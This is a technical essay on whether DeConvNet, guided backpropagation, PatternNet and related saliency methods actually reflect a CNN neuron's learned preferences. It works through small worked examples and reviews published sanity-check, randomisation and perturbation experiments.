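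A first-layer neuron's DeConvNet picture is a single copy of its filter. With random weights that copy is noise, so an edge or a patch of colour would be good evidence of learning. A picture resembles the photograph only when it adds up many filters, which can happen as early as the second layer if the weights there are random. A trained second-layer neuron may rely on a few particular filters, and the theory doesn't predict what its picture looks like.

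Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that similar pictures from trained and untrained networks don't necessarily show that a method is insensitive to the weights. Most ImageNet photographs show one centred object. A random network's picture may highlight that object because the photograph contains little else, while a trained network's picture may highlight it because the network uses it. The two pictures would then look alike even if the method were perfectly sensitive to the weights.

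To separate these cases, they put two small photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained ResNet18 to name only the object from one group of classes, which included espresso. Guided backpropagation highlighted both photographs in the random network and in one trained on ordinary ImageNet images. After training on the new task, it highlighted only the espresso. This is a good reply to the claim that guided backpropagation ignores what a network has learned, although they show only example pictures and don't measure the effect over many images.

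It is unclear whether the reply also helps the DeConvNet, which they didn't test. The ReLU masks change when training changes which units fire, but the DeConvNet doesn't use those masks. In deep layers of trained networks, Mahendran and Vedaldi found that guided backpropagation picked out foreground objects, while the DeConvNet's response was nearly uniform across the image.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a review of such methods, says of guided backpropagation that a map largely insensitive to the weights "cannot, by itself, support strong claims" about a particular model's reasoning. A trained network's picture could still carry some information. To look for it, a researcher can compare that picture with one made from the same photograph and the same switches rule, but with random weights. In VGG-16, this comparison would reveal the missing background. But most of that difference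 comes from the early layers, which all the higher neurons share. To learn about one particular neuron, the researcher has to compare its picture with another neuron's, using the same network and photograph.

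## Does the picture change when another neuron is chosen?

If a DeConvNet picture shows what a particular neuron responds to, two neurons that respond to different things should get different pictures, even from the same photograph and network. The method can fail this test even in the five-pixel network.

The neuron z computes ReLU(p₁ − p₂), where p₁ and p₂ are the steepest rises in brightness on the left and right of the image. Suppose we add a neuron y beside it:

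y = ReLU(3p₁ − 2p₂)

z fires only if the left rise is larger than the right one, but y still fires when the right rise is somewhat larger. For the image (0, 3, 0, 4, 4), the rises are 3 and 4, so z is 0 and y is 9 − 8 = 1.

Both neurons fire on image A, (0, 3, 3, 5, 4). The backward pass for y sends 3 to the left window and −2 to the right one, and the backward ReLU sets the −2 to zero.

| Neuron | Gradient | DeConvNet picture |
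|---|---|---|
| z | (−1, 1, 1, −1, 0) | (−1, 1, 0, 0, 0) |
| y | (−3, 3, 2, −2, 0) | (−3, 3, 0, 0, 0) |

The two DeConvNet pictures are identical once we match their contrast. The gradients still differ because they preserve each neuron's weighting of the right side relative to the left.

Choosing another neuron can still change the picture, since the picture for p₂ − p₁ covers different pixels. So the DeConvNet keeps some but not all differences between neurons, and only experiments can show how much it keeps in a real network.

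### One photograph, several neurons

Mahendran and Vedaldi ran a photograph of a house through AlexNet and kept the switches from that forward pass fixed. They then ran the backward pass from three starting points: the most active neuron in the layer, another neuron picked at random (provided its picture wasn't blank), and a random positive mixture of all the neurons. They did this for the last pooling layer and the class logits.

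The three pictures barely differed, particularly for the class logits. The mixture is the most informative case because its picture looked much like the top neuron's even though the mixture has no single preference. Mahendran and Vedaldi concluded that such pictures are "poor direct characterizations of neurons", especially deep ones. They judged the similarity by eye, so the experiment doesn't measure how much of the picture depends on the neuron.

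A fair comparison has to use neurons at the same position. Even two neurons in the same feature map get different pictures, because their windows differ. Mahendran and Vedaldi avoided this problem by using neurons at the centre of the image.

The window also explains why pictures from the last pooling layer look more focused than pictures of class logits, whose window is the whole image. To check this, Mahendran and Vedaldi took a guided backpropagation picture from that pooling layer and raised its values to the power 0.1. This makes faint values visible, since a value one thousandth of the maximum becomes about half of it. The picture covered a much larger area than it had seemed to, because its sides had been faint rather than absent. A backward pass with random filter weights faded towards the sides in a similar way, so the fading is not learned.

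This weakens one piece of evidence for the DeConvNet. For Zeiler and Fergus's photograph of a car, the DeConvNet's picture may have highlighted the lettering instead of the wheel partly because of where the neuron's window was.

### Does the picture at least pick out the object?

A picture that doesn't depend on the neuron could still mark the main object in the photograph. Mahendran and Vedaldi tested this on 4,276 ImageNet photographs in which people had outlined the foreground object. The photographs covered 445 categories, only 215 of which were among the 1,000 the networks were trained on.

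For each photograph, they made a picture from the most active class logit and gave it to GrabCut, a program that uses a rough guess of an object's location to separate the object from its background. As a baseline, they gave GrabCut the same blurred central blob for every photograph. In the table, accuracy is the percentage of pixels that GrabCut labelled correctly, and overlap is the area shared by the predicted and true objects as a percentage of the area that either covers.

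| Starting guess | Accuracy, AlexNet | Overlap, AlexNet | Accuracy, VGG-16 | Overlap, VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 82.82 | 57.07 | 82.45 | 56.33 |
| Guided backpropagation | 82.31 | 55.57 | 83.29 | 56.25 |
| DeConvNet | 75.85 | 48.26 | 76.52 | 48.16 |
| Central blob (no network) | 78.97 | 46.27 | 78.97 | 46.27 |

The DeConvNet scored about 2 points higher than the blob on overlap and 2 to 3 points lower on accuracy. Its pictures were therefore little more useful to GrabCut for locating the object than assuming it was near the centre, where photographers tend to put their subjects. Mahendran and Vedaldi suspect that GrabCut works better with diffuse maps because sharp ones can leave holes in the object. Sharpness can't explain the DeConvNet's result, though, because guided backpropagation gives even sharper pictures and scored well. A likelier cause is that the DeConvNet doesn't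 use the ReLU masks.

A method can score high here without depending on the neuron. Mahendran and Vedaldi found that the gradient and guided backpropagation highlight whatever object the network detected in the forward pass, whichever class logit they start from. So the gradient, which scored best in the AlexNet column, was also barely selective.

### Two classes, one photograph

Nie and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about the gradient. For each of 10,000 ImageNet photographs, they picked two class logits at random, made a picture from each logit with VGG-16, and measured the distance between the two pictures (the square root of the summed squared differences). The average distance was much larger for the gradient than for the DeConvNet or guided backpropagation, both in the trained network and in one with random weights. In the trained network, the DeConvNet's pictures differed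 slightly more than guided backpropagation's.

Nie and colleagues cite Mahendran and Vedaldi as having already observed that the gradient is sensitive to the class, but Mahendran and Vedaldi report the opposite. The results can be reconciled because the two groups measured different things. Gradient pictures are noisy, and two unrelated noise images of length 1 are about 1.4 apart, close to the distance between two unrelated drawings. A gradient can therefore change at nearly every pixel while the noise stays over the same object. The distance would then be large, even though someone judging by eye would see little change.

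A large distance is therefore weak evidence that the gradient shows what matters to each class. The small distance for the DeConvNet is stronger evidence that the DeConvNet doesn't show this, because a picture that hardly changes can't show much difference between two classes. The survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) likewise describes both the DeConvNet and guided backpropagation as "not class discriminative".

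Nie and colleagues also altered a photograph of a panda so that VGG-16 classified it as a busby, a tall fur hat. They shifted its pixels very slightly in directions that increase the network's error, a standard way to fool an image classifier. The gradient picture changed greatly, but the DeConvNet and guided backpropagation pictures stayed almost the same.

This test is realistic because people often want an explanation when a network makes a strange mistake, and here the DeConvNet would have shown them only a panda. The test is less convincing as evidence for the gradient. A useful control would be a random change of the same size that leaves the prediction at "panda". If the gradient picture changed just as much, its sensitivity would have little to do with the class.

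### Changing the weights instead of the neuron

Weight-randomisation tests address almost the same question. Each class logit has its own list of weights in the last layer, so choosing another class swaps one list for another. Randomising the last layer replaces the chosen class's list with one that belongs to no class. If the picture barely changes, it can't depend much on which class the researcher chose.

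Adebayo and colleagues randomised the weights from the top layer down, and also one layer at a time. The layers below a randomised one process the photograph as before, so they keep their switches and masks. The top-down test therefore resembles Mahendran and Vedaldi's experiment, because in both the signal from above changes while the recorded information below stays the same.

They compared the pictures before and after by correlating the ranks of the pixels, comparing the directions of edges, and computing SSIM (structural similarity), a score that compares small patches of two images and equals 1 if they are identical. The gradient pictures changed, but the guided backpropagation pictures did not. An edge detector, which uses no neural network, also produced pictures strikingly similar to those from guided backpropagation.

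Because of the bug in their code, Adebayo and colleagues have since published an erratum that limits this invariance to the weights of higher layers. The correction makes little difference to whether the picture changes with the choice of neuron, since two neurons in a high layer share all the lower layers.

Sixt and colleagues compared pictures for the correct class with pictures for a random one. The methods fell into two groups, one with SSIM very close to 1 and the other with scores between 0.4 and 0.8. The same grouping appeared in the weight-randomisation test. Sixt and colleagues' test also showed that the DeConvNet fails. Adebayo and colleagues didn't test the DeConvNet, although *Local Additive Feature Attribution* credits them with showing that "deconvolution" fails.

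One of their examples is a photograph of a Persian cat and a King Charles spaniel. They explained each class with a version of layer-wise relevance propagation that passes back only positive contributions. The two resulting pictures looked identical, even though one should have marked the cat and the other the dog.

### Why signals from different neurons become alike

Nie and colleagues think the DeConvNet is insensitive to the choice of neuron because the neurons in VGG-16's first fully connected layer all have nearly the same picture. If so, every class logit's picture would be a sum of near-copies, since the backward ReLU leaves no negative multipliers. But the weight histograms they rely on don't establish that the neurons' pictures are alike.

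Sixt and colleagues offer a more general argument for methods that pass back only positive contributions. Each step of such a backward pass multiplies the signal by a matrix with no negative entries, and repeated multiplication pushes different signals towards the same direction. Take two neurons whose signals are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and multiply both repeatedly by the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2):

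| Layers passed | Signal from the first neuron | Signal from the second neuron | Angle between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 90° |
| 1 | (2, 1) | (1, 2) | 37° |
| 2 | (5, 4) | (4, 5) | 13° |
| 3 | (14, 13) | (13, 14) | 4° |

After enough layers, the combined matrix is close to rank 1, so its columns all point in nearly the same direction. Choosing another neuron then changes little besides the picture's contrast or overall sign. Sixt and colleagues prove that an infinite product of non-negative matrices converges to rank 1 under mild conditions. In their simulations with matrices shaped like VGG-16's layers, a computer could no longer distinguish the signals after seven multiplications.

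The theorem doesn't cover the DeConvNet, because its transposed filters contain negative weights and its backward ReLU is not a matrix multiplication. Sixt and colleagues acknowledge this, say that the ReLU leads to "a different failure", and refer to the analysis by Nie and colleagues.

Still, we can calculate how the backward ReLU draws signals together in a network with random weights. Cosine similarity measures how closely two signals agree in direction: it is 0 at right angles and 1 if the directions are the same. Suppose two signals meet at an angle θ. If a wide, fully connected layer has random Gaussian weights, then after the transposed weights and the backward ReLU their cosine similarity is

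(sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ)/π

The signals from two different neurons start at right angles. Applying the formula once for each backward ReLU on the way down gives:

| Chosen neurons | Backward ReLUs on the way down | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 2 | 1 | 0.32 |
| Layer 3 | 2 | 0.49 |
| Layer 5 | 4 | 0.68 |
| Class logits, 8-layer network | 7 | 0.81 |
| Class logits, 16-layer network | 15 | 0.92 |

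The similarity rises because the ReLU leaves no negative values. Wherever both signals are non-zero, they are both positive, so they are always somewhat similar when they enter the next layer. The gradient's mask keeps or removes values regardless of their sign, so in the same random network two gradient signals stay at right angles on average.

Trained convolutional layers are neither random nor fully connected, so these numbers are only a guide. But they fit the finding that the choice of neuron affects the picture less in deeper layers, and they show how the picture can stay much the same even if no two neurons have similar weights.

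Sixt and colleagues measured the same effect in trained networks. For each of 200 photographs, they started the backward pass at the final layer with five different random signals and tracked how similar the signals became as they moved back toward the input. The similarity reached at least 0.99 for all their methods except two. One was DeepLIFT, which compares the photograph with a reference image and lets positive and negative contributions mix. The other was a version of layer-wise relevance propagation that amounts to multiplying the gradient by the image.

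### The dispute over masks and switches

Gu, Yang and Tresp (2018), in *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation*, give a different cause. A given photograph activates the same units, and the same positions hold the maximum in the pooling windows, whichever class the researcher wants to explain. The backward signal can travel only through those units and positions, so it reaches the same pixels for every class. Gu and colleagues developed this argument for layer-wise relevance propagation and extended it to the DeConvNet, guided backpropagation and the gradient.

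Sixt and colleagues reject this, writing that the insensitivity "is not caused by missing ReLU masks and Pooling switches". But Gu and colleagues say, correctly, that the masks and switches are the same for every class, not that they are missing.

Shared masks and switches can't be the whole cause, though. The gradients of z and y use the same masks and switches and reach the same four pixels, but have different values there. The masks and switches limit which pixels the signal can reach, and the backward rule determines whether the values there still reflect the chosen neuron. So Gu and colleagues' argument helps explain why every picture has the photograph's layout, but the merging of signals better explains why the neuron's own contribution disappears.

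Their argument also applies less well to the DeConvNet than to relevance propagation. The DeConvNet does not use the masks, and its backward ReLU can block the signal along different paths for different neurons. This is why the pictures for p₁ − p₂ and p₂ − p₁ appear on different pixels.

Gu and colleagues also provide the best evidence that similar pictures can hide real differences. They took a photograph that VGG-16 classified as a toyshop and chose eight active neurons in the first fully connected layer. All eight have the whole image as their window, so position can't explain any difference between them. Relevance propagation gave eight almost identical pictures.

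For each neuron, Gu and colleagues then made a second picture with the sign of all the neuron's weights reversed, subtracted it from the first, and kept only the positive remainder. The subtraction removes whatever the two pictures have in common. The remainders marked different toys, including a lion, a gorilla, a monkey and a panda, though those for two neurons both marked a tiger. To check the result, they covered a 9 by 9 pixel patch at the brightest point of each remainder. The neuron whose patch they covered often had the largest drop in activation.

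So these neurons depended on different parts of the photograph, but the ordinary pictures didn't show this. The experiment used relevance propagation, but the same subtraction also helps the DeConvNet in the five-pixel network. Reversing the signs of y's weights gives −3p₁ + 2p₂, whose picture is (0, 0, −2, 2, 0). Subtracting this from y's picture gives (−3, 3, 2, −2, 0), which is y's gradient and differs from z's. In a deeper network the subtraction wouldn't restore the exact gradient, because the backward ReLU deletes signals at several layers.

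Sixt and colleagues object that subtracting one picture from the other doesn't solve the underlying problem, because if the two are nearly identical, the useful part is only the tiny difference between them. For the cat and the spaniel, the total difference was only 0.00037 after they scaled each picture to run from 0 to 1.

### How much should the picture change?

Critics of the randomisation tests argue that a good picture should sometimes stay the same. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found that guided backpropagation did worse than the gradient when they randomised weights, but better when they altered the photograph. For the second test, they took the first 1,000 ImageNet validation photographs, blurred the 30 regions that each method ranked highest, and measured how far the class probability fell.

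One reason for the mismatch is that randomisation tests give good scores to noise. SSIM depends on how two pictures vary together, so two unrelated noise images score close to zero, which counts as the best possible result. A method that returned fresh noise each time, without using the network, would pass. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* likewise calls these tests necessary but not sufficient.

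Another reason is that randomising the upper layers leaves much of the network's behaviour unchanged. If the lower layers don't respond to a smooth patch of lake, no neuron above them can either, so the lake should be blank in every accurate picture. Strongly active units also tend to remain influential after the randomisation. Suppose 100 units have an activation of 5, another 100 have an activation of 1, and the next neuron has random weights. When the strong group's total contribution is positive, the weak group's contribution exceeds it only about 6% of the time.

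These points also apply to choosing another neuron, since two accurate pictures from one photograph should share their blank areas. But they are only a partial defence of the DeConvNet. It doesn't use the strength of activations on the way down, so it can't be keeping the same regions because the units there were strongly active. Binder and colleagues also complain that a randomised network is implausible and unlike anything people use, but this objection doesn't apply to Mahendran and Vedaldi's experiment, in which they chose a different neuron in a trained network.

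Binder and colleagues recommend using the randomisation test only to decide whether the weights have any effect on the picture, not to rank methods that pass. Zimmermann and Loho still used it in 2026 as a complementary check on their own method, while noting its shortcomings. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) supports the basic finding, since every tested method that leaves the gradient rule unmodified was sensitive to random weights.

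A method can also help find important pixels without being sensitive to the class. When Gu and colleagues covered a small patch at the highest-ranked point of each picture, the correct class's score in VGG-16 fell by an average of 0.448 with guided backpropagation, 0.376 with the gradient and 0.081 with a random point. If a photograph contains one object, covering that object lowers the correct score even if the method would have produced the same picture for any other class. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) attributes both the useful location and the insensitivity to weights to the removal of negative signals, which makes the result align with the input. It analyses guided backpropagation and three other methods, but not the DeConvNet.

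Yona and Greenfeld add an experiment in which the right answer does change. They drew extra shapes on images of handwritten digits and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. Guided backpropagation marked the digit for the first network and the shape for the second. However, the networks were trained separately, so their masks and switches could differ throughout. The experiment shows that training can change the picture, but not that two neurons in the same network would get different pictures.

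### Lower layers and new photographs

Most of these experiments used class logits or relevance signals that start at the last layer. Zeiler and Fergus mainly used the DeConvNet for feature maps in layers 2 to 5, where the case against it is weaker. A first-layer neuron's picture is a copy of its filter, so neurons with different filters always get different pictures. From layer 2, the signal passes through only one backward ReLU. Mahendran and Vedaldi's published comparison starts at the last pooling layer, so it doesn't show where between layer 2 and that layer the choice of neuron stops affecting the picture.

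Another defence is that similar pictures are sometimes correct. If two neurons fire because of the same dog's face, both pictures should show the face. For image A, the same rise on the left increases both z and y. This defence works if the picture is only meant to show what raised the activation in one photograph. It doesn't work for the random mixture, or for neurons that depend on different things, like the eight in the toyshop.

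The strongest reply is that Zeiler and Fergus chose new photographs for each feature map, so the switches changed along with the neuron. Mahendran and Vedaldi accept that the switches then give information about the neuron, but only indirectly. The pictures for a dog-face map and a bird-leg map come from different photographs, so they would differ even if the backward pass did not depend on which neuron it started from.

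A researcher can separate the photograph's influence from the neuron's by keeping the same photograph and changing the neuron. For example, they can choose a photograph that strongly activates the dog-face map, then run the backward pass from the bird-leg neuron at the same position. If a dog's face still appears, the face comes from the photograph.

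## Does a neuron's weight vector show the pattern it detects?

The objections so far concern the switches and the ReLUs. Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017) raised one that depends on neither in *Learning how to explain neural networks*. A DeConvNet produces images from filters, and a filter need not look like the signal it extracts. They argue that an explanation method should at least correctly explain the simplest network, a single linear neuron, and that the DeConvNet doesn't.

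### A neuron with two pixels

In their example, a quantity y brightens only the first of two pixels. An unrelated quantity e brightens both equally, as a change in lighting would. Each image is

x = (1, 0)y + (1, 1)e

In the input (y + e, e), the part that depends on y is the signal, and the part that depends on e is the distractor. The only filter that outputs y is (1, −1), which cancels e because (y + e) − e = y.

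If y is 1 and e is 2, the image is (3, 2) and the output is 1. With no pooling or ReLU, the DeConvNet multiplies the output by the filter and draws (1, −1), a light pixel beside a dark one. But the signal in this image is (1, 0). The second pixel doesn't depend on y, and the neuron uses it only to subtract the lighting from the first.

With a different distractor, the best filter changes even though the signal stays the same:

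| Distractor direction | Best filter, and DeConvNet picture | Signal direction |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (1, −1) | (1, 0) |
| (2, 1) | (1, −2) | (1, 0) |
| (1, −1) | (1, 1) | (1, 0) |

The filter must be at right angles to the distractor, so its direction changes whenever the distractor's does. Changing the signal has less effect. If the distractor stays at (1, 1) and the signal moves to (3, 1), the best filter is (½, −½), which gives the same picture as before at half the contrast.

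The argument comes from a brain-imaging paper, *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013). In one example, two sensors have weights of the same size, but one records brain activity plus the heartbeat and the other records only the heartbeat. Anyone who read the weights as a map of brain activity would wrongly place some of it at the second sensor. In another example, one channel has a correlation of 0.83 with the condition to be predicted and the other has 0.04. The best classifier gives the second channel twice the weight of the first, because this cancels noise and raises the correlation to 0.92.

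Photographs can contain such distractors too. *XAI-TRIS* (Clark, Wilming and Haufe, 2023) gives the example of background pixels that show the lighting, which a network can use to correct an object's brightness.

### Computing the pattern

Kindermans and colleagues want to draw the signal's direction, which Haufe and colleagues call the pattern, instead of the filter. In a real network nobody knows the signal in advance, so they estimate the pattern from data.

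Let w be the filter and w′ its transpose, so that the neuron's output before the ReLU is y = w′x. Suppose the signal in an image is ay, where a is the unknown pattern. The remainder, x − ay, should then contain only distractors, which are uncorrelated with the output:

cov[x − ay, y] = cov[x, y] − a var[y] = 0

Therefore a = cov[x, y] / var[y]. Since y = w′x, the numerator is cov[x]w and the denominator is w′cov[x]w, where cov[x] is the table of variances and covariances of the pixels. This gives

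a = cov[x]w / (w′cov[x]w)

In the example, let y have variance s and e have variance t. The first pixel then has variance s + t, the second has variance t, and their covariance is t. Multiplying the covariance matrix by the filter (1, −1) gives (s + t − t, t − t) = (s, 0). Dividing by the denominator, s, gives the correct pattern, (1, 0).

Each entry of the pattern is the slope of a regression that predicts one pixel from the neuron's output, whereas the filter predicts the output from the pixels.

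A neuron's weight vector and the pattern it detects can point in the same direction. Haufe and colleagues point out that they do when the inputs are uncorrelated, though the inputs must also have equal variances. They can also do so when the inputs are correlated. For example, the five-pixel network's filter, (−1, 1), has the pattern (−½, ½) whenever its two pixels have equal variance, however strongly they are correlated. The objection doesn't apply to that filter, so how much it matters in a trained network is an empirical question.

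### Testing the filters of VGG-16

To answer it, Kindermans and colleagues needed a way to score an estimate of the signal without knowing the true signal. If S(x) is the estimate, their score is

ρ(S) = 1 − max corr(w′x, v′(x − S(x)))

where the maximum is over all possible weight vectors v. In words, we subtract the estimated signal from the input and look for the weighted sum of what remains that best predicts the neuron's output. If the estimate has captured the whole signal, nothing in the remainder predicts the output, and the score is 1. If the remainder still predicts the output perfectly, the score is 0.

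In the two-pixel example, subtracting the estimate along the pattern leaves (e, e), which is unrelated to y, so the pattern scores 1. Subtracting the estimate along the filter, (½, −½)y, leaves y/2 + e in both pixels. If y and e have equal variance, this remainder has a correlation of 0.45 with y, so the filter scores 0.55.

The score doesn't measure the angle between the filter and the pattern, though. That angle is 45 degrees here whatever the variances are, but the filter's score rises to 0.84 if e varies three times as much as y and falls to 0.02 if e varies a tenth as much. The score also can't be used to evaluate an estimate that returns the entire image, because such an estimate would leave no remainder.

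Kindermans and colleagues applied the score to the neurons of a trained VGG-16. They used half of the ImageNet training photographs to compute patterns, the other half to find the best v for each neuron, and the 50,000 validation photographs for the final scores. They also tried a version with two patterns per neuron, one for inputs that give a positive output and one for the rest. The positive pattern is

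a₊ = (E₊[xy] − E₊[x]E[y]) / (w′E₊[xy] − w′E₊[x]E[y])

where E is an average over all inputs and E₊ an average over those with a positive output.

Random directions removed almost none of the information about the output. Filters did reasonably well in the first layer but much worse in deeper layers, and both kinds of pattern did much better than filters. The single pattern is expected to score well, because its formula removes exactly the correlation that lowers the score. The filters' low scores are more informative, because they mean that deeper filters generally don't point along the patterns.

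First-layer filters may better show the patterns they detect because many are striped edge detectors. In photographs, the correlation between two pixels depends mostly on the distance between them, and multiplying a striped filter by a covariance table with this property changes the filter's size more than its shape. The five-pixel network's filter agrees with its pattern for the same reason.

### PatternNet

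Kindermans and colleagues propose PatternNet, a backward pass that multiplies the signal by patterns instead of filters. Otherwise it follows the gradient's rules, not the DeConvNet's. Because the ReLU mask blocks the signal at neurons whose output is zero, PatternNet needs only the positive patterns. Computing the patterns takes a few hours for VGG-16, and after that each picture needs only one backward pass.

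PatternNet's published pictures show objects in detail and in roughly their own colours, while the DeConvNet's show faint outlines. But PatternNet, like the DeConvNet, takes masks and switches from the photograph, so some of that detail may be copied from the photograph.

Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2021), in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, tested PatternNet on linear classifiers trained on artificial 8-by-8-pixel images in which the signal's location was known. The signal occupied both left corners, and a distractor occupied both upper corners. For a linear classifier, the DeConvNet's picture is just the filter, and the filters gave weight to the upper right corner, where there was no signal. PatternNet recovered both left corners and ignored the right side.

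This confirms that the formula works on noisy data. But the test favours patterns, because Wilming and colleagues counted a pixel as important only if it was statistically related to the class, which is what a pattern measures. They also noticed that PatternNet's pictures for single images barely resembled those images and closely matched its average picture. This is unavoidable for a linear neuron, because the picture is always the same pattern multiplied by the neuron's output.

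With more than one layer, PatternNet can be wrong even if every neuron is linear. For several outputs, Haufe and colleagues' formula corrects for correlations between them. PatternNet computes each neuron's pattern separately, without this correction. *Investigating the influence of noise and distractors* (Kindermans, Müller and colleagues, 2016), which presents a forerunner of the method, describes the independence of neurons as a simplifying assumption.

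Suppose two pixels are independent and have equal variance. Two hidden neurons copy pixel 1, a third copies pixel 2, and the top neuron computes ½h₁ + ½h₂ + h₃, which is the sum of the two pixels. The top neuron's true pattern is (½, ½). PatternNet sends ½ back to each hidden neuron. Pixel 1 then receives 1 in total from the two neurons that copy it, while pixel 2 receives ½, so pixel 1 wrongly looks twice as important.

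Correlated inputs also make the patterns of different neurons more alike. If the covariance table has rows (5, 4) and (4, 5), the filters (1, 0) and (0, 1) are at right angles, but their patterns are only 13 degrees apart. This partly explains the finding by Sixt and colleagues that PatternNet loses information about later layers. PatternNet therefore doesn't solve the problem of pictures that hardly depend on the chosen neuron.

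### Removing the pixels that matter

The other large test in the 2017 paper measures whether a signal estimate helps to locate the pixels that VGG-16 relies on. Kindermans and colleagues turned each estimate into a heat map by multiplying it by the filter, pixel by pixel, and repeating this layer by layer. For the image (3, 2) in the two-pixel example, the heat maps are:

| Assumed signal | Estimate | Heat map |
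|---|---|---|
| The whole image | (3, 2) | (3, −2) |
| Along the filter | (½, −½) | (½, ½) |
| Along the pattern | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |

Each heat map adds up to the output, 1, but they divide it differently between the pixels.

For real photographs, they ranked 9-by-9-pixel patches by their total heat-map value, replaced the highest-ranked patches with their average colour, and recorded how the class probability fell. The positive patterns gave the steepest fall by a wide margin, followed by the whole-image estimate, the filter, the single pattern and a random order.

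The paper shows the size of the effect only as curves. *Seminar elaboration of Learning how to explain neural networks* (Kleinicke, 2018) reports that with the positive patterns, the probability fell from about 72% to 59% after 20 patches, which cover roughly 3% of the photograph. Twenty random patches lowered the probability by less than one percentage point.

The single pattern did worse than the filter here, although it had done much better on the signal score. So a good estimate of the signal doesn't guarantee a good ranking of the pixels. The result is also little evidence about the DeConvNet, because the heat maps are not PatternNet pictures, and the filter-based heat map represents an assumption that Kindermans and colleagues attribute to the DeConvNet but leaves out the DeConvNet's backward ReLU.

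### What the neuron uses and what comes with its output

The two-pixel example shows that a filter is a poor picture of the signal, but not that it is a poor picture of what the neuron responds to.

From any image, a step of length 1 along the filter, (0.71, −0.71), raises the output by 1.41, more than a step of the same length in any other direction. A step of length 1 along the pattern, (1, 0), raises it by only 1. If pixel values run from −1 to 1, the image with the highest output is (1, −1), which looks like the filter and gives an output of 2. The 2016 paper itself describes the weight vector as the direction of steepest ascent.

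For a linear neuron, we can use the filter to answer two of the four questions about what a neuron responds to: which small change would alter the activation, and which possible image would activate the neuron most. We can use the pattern to answer a version of the question about retained information, for one neuron instead of a layer. If we know only the neuron's output for an image, the pattern gives the best linear guess at how that image differs from the average.

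Kindermans and colleagues take the cause of the activation to be the signal, which in the example is only in the first pixel. But raising the second pixel of (3, 2) from 2 to 3 lowers the output from 1 to 0. The second pixel therefore also helps determine the activation, and the DeConvNet correctly shows that making it darker increases the activation. The pattern leaves this out because it describes which pixels y affected before the image reached the network, while the filter describes how the network uses those pixels.

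Confusing a neuron's weight vector with the pattern it detects can lead to mistakes in either direction. Kleinicke mentions a photograph of a mailbox for which PatternNet's visualization also showed a person standing beside it, and concludes that the person mattered for the classification. But something can appear in a pattern because it often accompanies the output, even if the network doesn't use it.

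The pattern also depends on the images used to compute it. Here is the same neuron, with the filter (1, −1), on three sets of images:

| Images | Pattern |
|---|---|
| y brightens pixel 1, and e brightens both pixels | (1, 0) |
| y darkens pixel 2, and e brightens both pixels | (0, −1) |
| The two pixels vary independently and equally | (½, −½) |

The neuron gives the same output for any given image in all three cases, so the differences come entirely from the data. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) analyzes a similar two-pixel problem. It finds that a pattern correctly gives no importance to a pixel that contains only the distractor, but that people need to know the data distribution to interpret the output of explanation methods. A pattern computed from ImageNet describes VGG-16's neurons on ImageNet photographs. The same neurons could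 have quite different patterns on X-ray images, even with unchanged filters.

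## How other tests of a neuron's preferences compare

A researcher can check a picture of a neuron by running the network on new images. If the picture marks the right part of a photograph, destroying that part should lower the neuron's activation. If it shows the pattern that activates the neuron most, an image of that pattern should activate the neuron strongly. And if it helps people understand the neuron, they should be able to predict which new images will activate it. The DeConvNet does fairly well on the first check, though only for class scores. The main experiments on prediction did not include the DeConvNet.

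### Destroying the regions that matter most

Zeiler and Fergus judged their grey-square test by eye. Samek and colleagues turned this kind of test into a score. Their method, region perturbation, fills small squares of a photograph with random pixels, starting with the squares that a picture (a "heatmap") ranks highest. The score is the average drop along the way:

AOPC = (1/(L + 1)) Σₖ (f(x₀) − f(xₖ)), with k running from 0 to L

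Here x₀ is the original photograph, xₖ is the photograph after k squares, f is the score of the predicted class and L is the number of squares. The name stands for "area over the perturbation curve", and the final figure is an average over all the photographs.

The AOPC is higher when the more important squares are destroyed first. Suppose destroying one square lowers a class score by 4 and destroying another lowers it by 2. If the score starts at 10 and the more important square goes first, the scores are 10, 6 and 4, and the AOPC is (0 + 4 + 6)/3 = 3.3. In the opposite order, the scores are 10, 8 and 4, and the AOPC is 2.7. In the experiment, L was 100, so the destroyed squares covered 15.7% of the photograph. Samek and colleagues repeated each run ten times with new random pixels.

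They compared the DeConvNet with the gradient and with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). LRP starts from the class score and divides it among the neurons of the layer below according to how much each contributed, then repeats this down to the pixels. In its simplest form, neuron i receives

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (aᵢwᵢⱼ / Σₖ aₖwₖⱼ) Rⱼ

where aᵢ is its activation, wᵢⱼ is its weight to neuron j in the layer above, and Rⱼ is the share that neuron j has already received. For the neuron z and image A of the five-pixel network, the result is (0, 3, 3, −5, 0), which adds up to the activation, 1. The −5 marks the bright fourth pixel as evidence against the neuron firing.

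The DeConvNet can't show evidence against a class, because it deletes this information as it passes the signal back to the image. When Samek and colleagues used LRP to explain the class "9" for a handwritten 3, LRP marked the gap at the upper left, where a 9 would have a stroke closing the loop, as evidence against a 9.

LRP had the highest AOPC on all three collections of photographs, followed by the DeConvNet and then the gradient. On SUN397, the gradient did worse than the random order. The network was trained on a different collection of scenes, and Samek and colleagues suggest that the gradient works poorly on photographs unlike those used in training.

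This is the DeConvNet's best result against the gradient, and it conflicts with the GrabCut experiment, in which the gradient located objects better. Part of the explanation may be that region perturbation rewards only drops in the score. For both methods, Samek and colleagues ranked squares by the size of the values, ignoring their sign. On image A, the gradient then ranks pixels 3 and 4 as high as pixels 1 and 2. But covering pixels 3 and 4 *raises* z, because the rise there was lowering it. The DeConvNet leaves that rise out and ranks pixels 1 and 2 first, so it does better on this test, even though the rise does affect the neuron.

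All five researchers had helped to invent LRP, but the design of their test doesn't obviously favour it. They used networks that other people had trained, and the test doesn't depend on the shares adding up to the class score.

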